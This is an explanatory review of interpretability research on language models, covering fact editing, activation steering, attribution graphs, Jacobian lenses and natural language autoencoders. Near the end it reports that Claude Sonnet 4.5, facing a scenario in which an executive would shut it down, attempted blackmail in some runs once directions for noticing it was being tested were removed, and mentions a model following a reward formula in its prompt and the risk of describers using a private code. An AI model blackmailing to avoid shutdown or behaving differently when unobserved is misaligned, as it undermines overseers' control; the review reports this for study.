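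These edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. Human readers also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited by a constrained form of fine-tuning.

### What it means for a fact to be "stored there"

Edits generalised best in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the facts are stored there. But they had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicts where an edit of that fact will work. They edited each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at several layers.

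Tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. In most layers, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was close to zero, and at layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, it was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be located well outside the layers researchers normally edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked.

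One reason for caution is that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects instead. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from noisy prompts like those used in tracing. In all these variants, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation.

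An edit in one layer may override information that other layers add to the residual stream. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it did so before the edit. Causal tracing shows which activations carry information that leads to the answer. Neither editing nor causal tracing establishes that a fact is stored in one layer and nowhere else. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could hold a given fact.

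Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested an earlier method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a direction to their outputs. With this simple edit, the selected heads worked much better than random ones, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located there. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were equally effective alone, and the probes had not scored highly on any of those 5.

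A trained edit can use anything the later layers respond to, so it may create a behaviour at a place that previously had no part in it. Patching is less exposed to this problem because it inserts activations that the model produced on another input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) recommends finding the components responsible for a behaviour first and then manipulating them. But the results on editing suggest that finding the best place to change a behaviour requires a separate search.

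### Steering and how it compares with prompting

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, without changing the weights. A common way to find the direction is to collect activations from examples that show the desired behaviour and from examples that show its opposite, then subtract the averages:

d = (average of h over positive examples) − (average of h over negative examples)

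new h = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then d is (2, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 moves an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 4).

A steering direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, as it did when Anthropic made Claude 3 Sonnet mention the Golden Gate Bridge. That demonstration is good evidence that the bridge feature can influence the output. But one example cannot show how reliably steering works for other concepts, or whether it works better than asking the model to talk about a bridge.

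*AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods on many concepts, and prompting did better than all of them. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than several simple baselines. The benchmark uses language models to judge the results and to write examples, such as answers to an instruction that bring in a given concept even if they are not fully coherent. Prompting is well suited to this kind of task. The result is a strong argument against steering as a routine way to control what a model writes about, but it matters less for experiments that use steering to test what a direction does.

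The poor result for sparse autoencoders may have come partly from the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. This partly restores the case for steering with these features, but relying on supervision loses some of the advantage of a method that finds features without labels.

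A feature that reliably indicates a concept may be the wrong one to change. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared six ways of finding a direction for a known concept, on 15 tasks and ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. Differences between average activations were best for detecting a concept, but methods based on gradients were generally better for changing the output. For a choice between "he" and "she", for example, the gradient for each word gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect that word's loss. Averaging differences between these gradients, instead of between activations, roughly doubled the effect of steering when the researchers also selected the best layer.

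The sparse autoencoders had the weakest average effect in this comparison. But Drechsel and Herbold measured only the probability of a target word, so the ranking might differ for longer texts. They also point out that activations differ between "he" and "she" only once the word is in the text, but steering has to act before the model produces it. When they selected features from the earlier position, the sparse autoencoders' average effect rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods.

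### Unnatural states and multiple routes

Strong steering can push activations far outside their normal range, where a change in the output may reflect general damage. Drechsel and Herbold therefore limited the strength of each intervention so that a general language modelling score fell by no more than 1%. Zero ablation and random noise can cause similar damage. Mean ablation is usually safer, but the mean can also be a state that no input produces. For example, if a model places the days of the week on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, which represents no day.

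Patching uses real activations, but it can combine activations that never occur together. After a patch, the output of one head may identify John as the repeated name while the output of another points to Mary's position. Wang and colleagues deliberately created such conflicts to separate the two signals from the S-inhibition heads. If a conflict arises by accident, the result may be weak evidence about the model's normal behaviour.

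A component can also affect the output by more than one route. Suppose a head raises the correct logit by 2 through one later head and lowers it by 2 through another. Removing the first head then leaves that logit unchanged, although both routes are active. This kind of cancellation could happen in real models, since the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small push the logits in opposite directions.

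Path patching can separate such routes, but there are too many to test them all. GPT-2 small has 24 components if each attention layer and each feed-forward layer counts as one. A signal can pass through or bypass each component, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes from input to output. Counting individual heads and token positions makes the number far larger. Researchers therefore follow the routes with the largest measured effects, and may miss any that matter only in combination.

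## Tracing the steps of a computation in large models

In circuit tracing, researchers replace parts of a large model with a simpler substitute. Within this substitute, they can calculate how strongly each feature influences every later one, rather than patching the model's routes one by one. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that may have led to one output. Researchers then test these steps by intervening in the original model.

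Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### A substitute for the feed-forward layers

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing a computation because they describe the activations at one point but not how the next layer transforms them. Neurons lie between the features of one layer and those of the next, and their nonlinear functions make the influence of one feature depend on what else is active. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the neurons with sparse features.

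Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If hₗ is the stream entering feed-forward layer l, then

zₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗhₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗzₖ

where the sum runs over the layers k from the first up to l. The list zₗ gives the strengths of layer l's features, and Dₖₗ contains the directions that layer k's features write to layer l. Training brings each ŷₗ close to the real output of its layer and penalises active features.

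Many layers may strengthen the same concept, and a cross-layer feature can represent this as one step instead of a chain. For one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The shorter path is easier to read but may be wrong. In another graph, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, an interaction that the cross-layer version hides if it really happens in the model.

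The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 22%. These errors build up if the transcoder replaces every feed-forward layer at once. An 18-layer research model with its feed-forward layers all replaced chose the same next token as the original model 50% of the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

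### From the substitute to a graph

To get closer to the original, researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They hold the attention patterns and the divisors in the rescaling steps fixed at the values recorded from the original model. At every layer and token, they also add an error term, the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's approximation of it. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. Since the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

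The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The direct influence of one feature on another is therefore

A = a × w

where a is the strength of the first feature. The number w depends on what the first feature writes, how the fixed attention heads carry it to other positions, and what the second feature reads. The influences on a feature add up to its total before the threshold.

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 2. It receives 5 × 0.6 = 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 2 × 0.5 = 1 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4.5. Without the "Dallas" feature the total would be 1.5, so the graph predicts that removing "Dallas" will switch "Texas" off.

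Even a short prompt can produce millions of such influences. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and discards the weak ones, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes. Researchers then use the texts that activate the remaining features to work out what they mean, and manually group features with similar roles. For a prompt about an acronym, for example, they combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered.

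Researchers test a graph by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before measuring any effects. Some of these checks are weak because the procedure blocks indirect effects in the layers where the researchers intervene, so features there are bound to change as the graph predicts. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence for the graph.

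### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state and then look up its capital, or have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, the "Texas" and capital-naming features promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

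When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then replaced the intermediate step. They identified features for California using the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger activation.

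A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the answer "Sacramento", because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The later layers must be able to look up the capital of whichever state is represented. The theory of associative memory does not explain this kind of chained lookup. But the swap does not measure how much the model's normal answer depends on "Texas" and how much on the memorised link.

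### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" from a different poem, which changed the final word only if they did it at the line break. They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

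These tests show that a word represented in advance can shape the whole line. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always write verse this way. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other half, or the model may have found those rhymes as it went along.

### Addition by approximate and exact paths

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works only with the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together determine the answer. (Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.)

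When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the path for the last digit stopped working but the estimate still worked. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9, which seems to confirm the account. Suppressing the final 9 gave a less neat result, 91 rather than the 92 one would expect from 6 plus 6.

The features for pairs of digits act like entries in a memorised addition table, and the design of the network helps explain why it needs them. A feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers, then applies a threshold to the total. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without also responding to a sum of 4 or 6.

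The model uses the same table entries in other tasks. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that other language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for a number's size with circles for its remainders. According to Ameisen and colleagues, these are the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only the size and these remainders preserved much of the models' ability to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use a version of the clock algorithm known from small networks, with a separate calculation for each remainder.

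In both accounts, the main point is that models calculate size and remainders in parallel and combine them at the end. A number's position on the circle for division by 10 determines its last digit, so a feature for "ends in 5" could correspond to one part of that circle. But circles cannot describe every important feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95. The studies used different models, so it is unclear whether the helix account omits such features or the models it describes lack them.

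### When a name is familiar but the answer is not

When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responds that it cannot find a record of him. According to the graph, this is the default response because features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

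Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the same features during the question about Jordan sometimes made the model sound unsure.

This mechanism suggests how a model might invent an answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known people and answers were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed these weakly active features, the model declined to answer.

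The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, although the graph suggests it should. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common those mechanisms are.

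One reason tracing fails is that error terms influence later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. Error terms can be a much bigger problem with unusual prompts. In one case, the model refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

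Holding attention patterns fixed causes a different problem. The graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the induction head's contribution, which is to match the two occurrences of "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked option B but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

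Each graph also applies to only one prompt. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no feature was active for all of them.

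A transcoder has connections between features that hold for every prompt, and for addition these form a readable network. For other tasks they are hard to use, because some strong connections are between features that are never active together, and these connections have no effect in practice.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about a long chain. The tests behind the individual cases are also coarse, since researchers usually changed whole groups of features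 and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

### Replications and extensions

Anthropic released open-source software for producing attribution graphs, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in its fellowship programme. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then collaborated on replications. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues present these on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

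One replication used a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on this model. The relevant features included some that become active just before the largest number in a sequence, one of which also responded to a date in Roman numerals.

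But these features behaved differently from the neurons. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. Part of the difference may be due to Goodfire selecting the features with a single prompt, whereas the earlier work combined many. The transcoder may also divide one general comparison into many narrow cases. Either way, a researcher who had only the graph would describe the mechanism differently from one who had studied the neurons.

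Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen returned to planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which links planning ability to model size. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they say a model plans a rhyme only if it predicts the word before writing it and this prediction causally affects the word it writes.

Several groups have also tried to explain attention. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so researchers can divide it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. A hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained attention patterns by the interactions between these pairs of features and added them to attribution graphs.

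One behaviour may also be spread over several heads, so no single head explains it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces whole attention layers with a larger set of sparse components, much as a transcoder replaces neurons. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these components with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and Neuronpedia has used them to redraw the Dallas graph. Anthropic researchers built *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a more exploratory tool for examining individual attention heads.

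Longer texts remain difficult to trace because each graph explains only one token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and condenses the results into one graph per sentence. This makes longer texts manageable, but it can miss steps at unselected tokens.

Other work extends the method to models that accept or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to an image generator, where each graph explains one feature at one position and one generation step, not a whole image.

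Grouping and labelling features by hand is another obstacle. *ADAG* (2026) automates both steps and traces influences between the model's own neurons, so it doesn't require training a transcoder. Using neurons is less of a compromise than it once seemed, because many transcoder features resemble single neurons. Automatic labels may still be wrong. Even for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature on all 10,000 problems with numbers below 100, they had first thought that a feature for adding 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5.

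The computation needed for training also limits the use of cross-layer transcoders on larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a common data-centre GPU. They estimate about 3,800 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features and a model with 9 billion parameters.

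## Decoding internal states into words

Before researchers can read an attribution graph, they have to train a transcoder and work out what its features mean. Lens methods need neither step, because they translate an activation directly into tokens from the model's vocabulary. Other methods use a language model to describe an activation in sentences. These descriptions are easy to read but can be wrong, and researchers need further experiments to check them.

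### Three lenses

The logit lens takes the residual stream h at an intermediate layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by the output matrix U, as the model normally does only after its final layer. This gives a ranked list of tokens for that layer. The method works fairly well in late layers, where the stream is already close to its final value. Earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions, which the output matrix cannot decode.

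The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer. Training adjusts them until the lens predicts the model's final output as closely as possible.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects h with a matrix J that needs no such training:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

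Each entry of J measures how much one number in the final stream changes, on average, when one number in h increases slightly. The average covers each position t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up words that the model may not write until later.

In an invented example, the stream has two numbers. The output matrix scores "red" by the first number and "Mars" by the second, and the later layers usually swap the numbers. If h is (2, 0), the logit lens scores "red" higher. Multiplying h by J gives (0, 2), so the J-lens scores "Mars" higher, as the output matrix would after the later layers' usual swap.

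Averaging over many texts matters because the effect of an activation depends on the context. Strengthening the representation of a spider makes "8" more likely when the question is about legs and "web" more likely in another text. Averaging leaves mainly the tendency to say "spider".

The table shows what each lens displays on a prompt whose answer is "red". To answer it, the model must first identify Mars. Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

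| Lens | Formula | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(U norm(h)) | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | softmax(U norm(Ah + b)) | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(U norm(Jh)) | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the weaknesses of the other two lenses, but broader tests gave the same ranking. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens found the concept most reliably in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens came last overall. The tuned lens predicts the model's output best of the three, and the J-lens predicts it worst through most of the network. A lens that predicts the answer early tends to hide the steps that lead to it. In the first third of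 the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b, which is the same for every input.

### The J-space and what enters it

At each layer, a token's row in the matrix UJ is its J-lens vector, a direction associated with saying that token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sparse combinations, which add at most k J-lens vectors with positive weights, where k is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum. These components account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and they hold lasting, abstract content only between about layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in later ones they show the token the model is about to write.

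The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain's specialised processes mostly work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues use the term for a set of representations with five properties. The model can report them, activate them on instruction, use them as intermediate steps in reasoning and pass the same one to many different computations, but it doesn't need them for routine processing. They tested most of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

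In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" across several layers. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction did, though much less often than telling the model to think about it.

To find out whether the model uses these representations, the researchers exchanged one concept for another:

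h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two concepts' J-lens vectors, c lists the strengths of these vectors in h, and σ swaps the two strengths. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" a strength of 0.5, the swap gives "spider" 0.5 and "ant" 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

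Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" vector contains some of the direction for "8".

To test whether directions outside the J-space might work just as well, the researchers also represented each intermediate concept by an average of activations, without using the J-lens. They split this average into its J-space component, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space representation at its original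 value, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

Swaps were less reliable when one concept had to serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" could change the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-space, especially numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number tokens may not match how it represents numbers.

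### When the model does without the J-space

The J-lens can also show a word that doesn't affect how the model does a task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it.

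In another test, the J-lens did not show information that the model was using. While the model broke lines of text at the right width, no line lengths appeared in the J-lens. Line lengths did appear when the researchers asked the model how long a line was, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines.

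When researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across many layers, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to output, so the failure was not simply an inability to say the answer. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements, and it fell much less on mathematics problems when the model could write out its steps. In a plain-language summary, Anthropic describes the model without its J-space as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", a stronger claim than these uneven results support.

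Some of these results are partly due to how the researchers chose the vectors. J-lens vectors are directions with a large average effect on output words, so we would expect changing them to change what the model reports. This choice probably also helps explain why feed-forward layers amplify them up to about ten times as much as random directions. The language and line-length results are more informative, because a large average effect on output does not explain why the same swap changes one task but not another.

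### What the workspace claim does and does not include

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space shares many functions of the brain's workspace but only some of its structure. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass, though such loops are central to workspace theory. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, likewise concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has such experience.

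The researchers also do not claim that monitoring the J-space would reveal every harmful plan, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass it. However, the J-lens did show words such as "fake" and "fictional" when Sonnet 4.5 was given a scenario in which an executive was about to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of this scenario, but it did in 13 of 180 runs after the researchers removed the directions for these words and related directions. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

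The J-lens has other limits. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. The researchers cannot interpret some readouts, and nobody has identified the mechanism that brings a representation into the J-space.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the outside experts invited to respond, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, the project's senior researcher, while the work was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Others have begun to rebuild the method. *JLence*, an independent implementation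 for four small open models, produces Jacobians that agree with a direct numerical check to within 1% or 2%. This agreement supports the calculation, but testing the workspace interpretation requires repeating the interventions.

### Language models as describers

To describe an activation in a sentence such as "the user probably wants reassurance", which a list of tokens cannot express, researchers insert the activation into a language model and have the model generate text. Patchscopes usually uses the model under study to describe its own activations. Researchers copy an activation from one run and insert it at a placeholder in a second prompt, which might ask the model to explain the word at that position. The model then continues the second prompt with the copied activation in place.

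Training the describer works considerably better. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations, using conversations for which researchers already know the answers. For example, the describer may receive activations from a conversation in which an assistant was told to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and learn to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles, which are describers of this kind, improve if they first learn a more general task, such as reconstructing the text an activation came from.

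Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this training only covers properties for which researchers can obtain the right answers (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The team trained its own activation oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. In a test case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

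### Training a description by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder needs no labelled questions. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Both learn to reduce the squared error

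|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with the description as its input and h as its target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a smaller error earns a higher reward. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The two models train in parallel on each batch of activations.

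Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

If the average squared distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean activation would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

Verbalisers that began as plain copies produced nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a token. To fix this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both halves of the autoencoder on these summaries before the main training. This initial training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Descriptions modelled on summaries of the text can therefore achieve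 a large part of the final score, even though Claude wrote those summaries without seeing any activations.

A high score does not guarantee that people can understand the descriptions, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

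Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, not counting the practice stage, and the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. By comparison, a J-lens readout requires one matrix multiplication per layer.

### Reading the state or guessing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with known facts in five kinds of test, one of which checked whether the descriptions mention traits of a user that the text implies. Scores rose during training for autoencoders of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tests are mainly evidence that the descriptions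 become more informative.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text, and training did not make these less frequent. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more often correct than names and quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

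False statements about the text are easy to catch, but the verbaliser may also draw conclusions that the original model never drew, and these are harder to detect. The verbaliser does not see the text, but the activation contains information about it, and the verbaliser is a capable language model whose training included writing plausible accounts of what another model is thinking. If an activation represents vodka, the verbaliser could add that the user is Russian. Asking an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian makes this error more likely, because the question suggests the answer. A lens uses a fixed matrix, which leaves much less room for invention.

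In one real case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language, which supports the descriptions.

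Another control is to edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The reconstructor turns the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers add the difference to the model's own activation. For the couplet about a starving rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted related words to match. The model then used a rhyme that fitted the edit about half the time. This might only show that adding a direction for "mouse" makes the model write "mouse".

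A second edit avoids that problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description led to more odd answers than adding a random direction did, even though the edit contained no instruction to give an odd number. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not reappear in the public version of the model.

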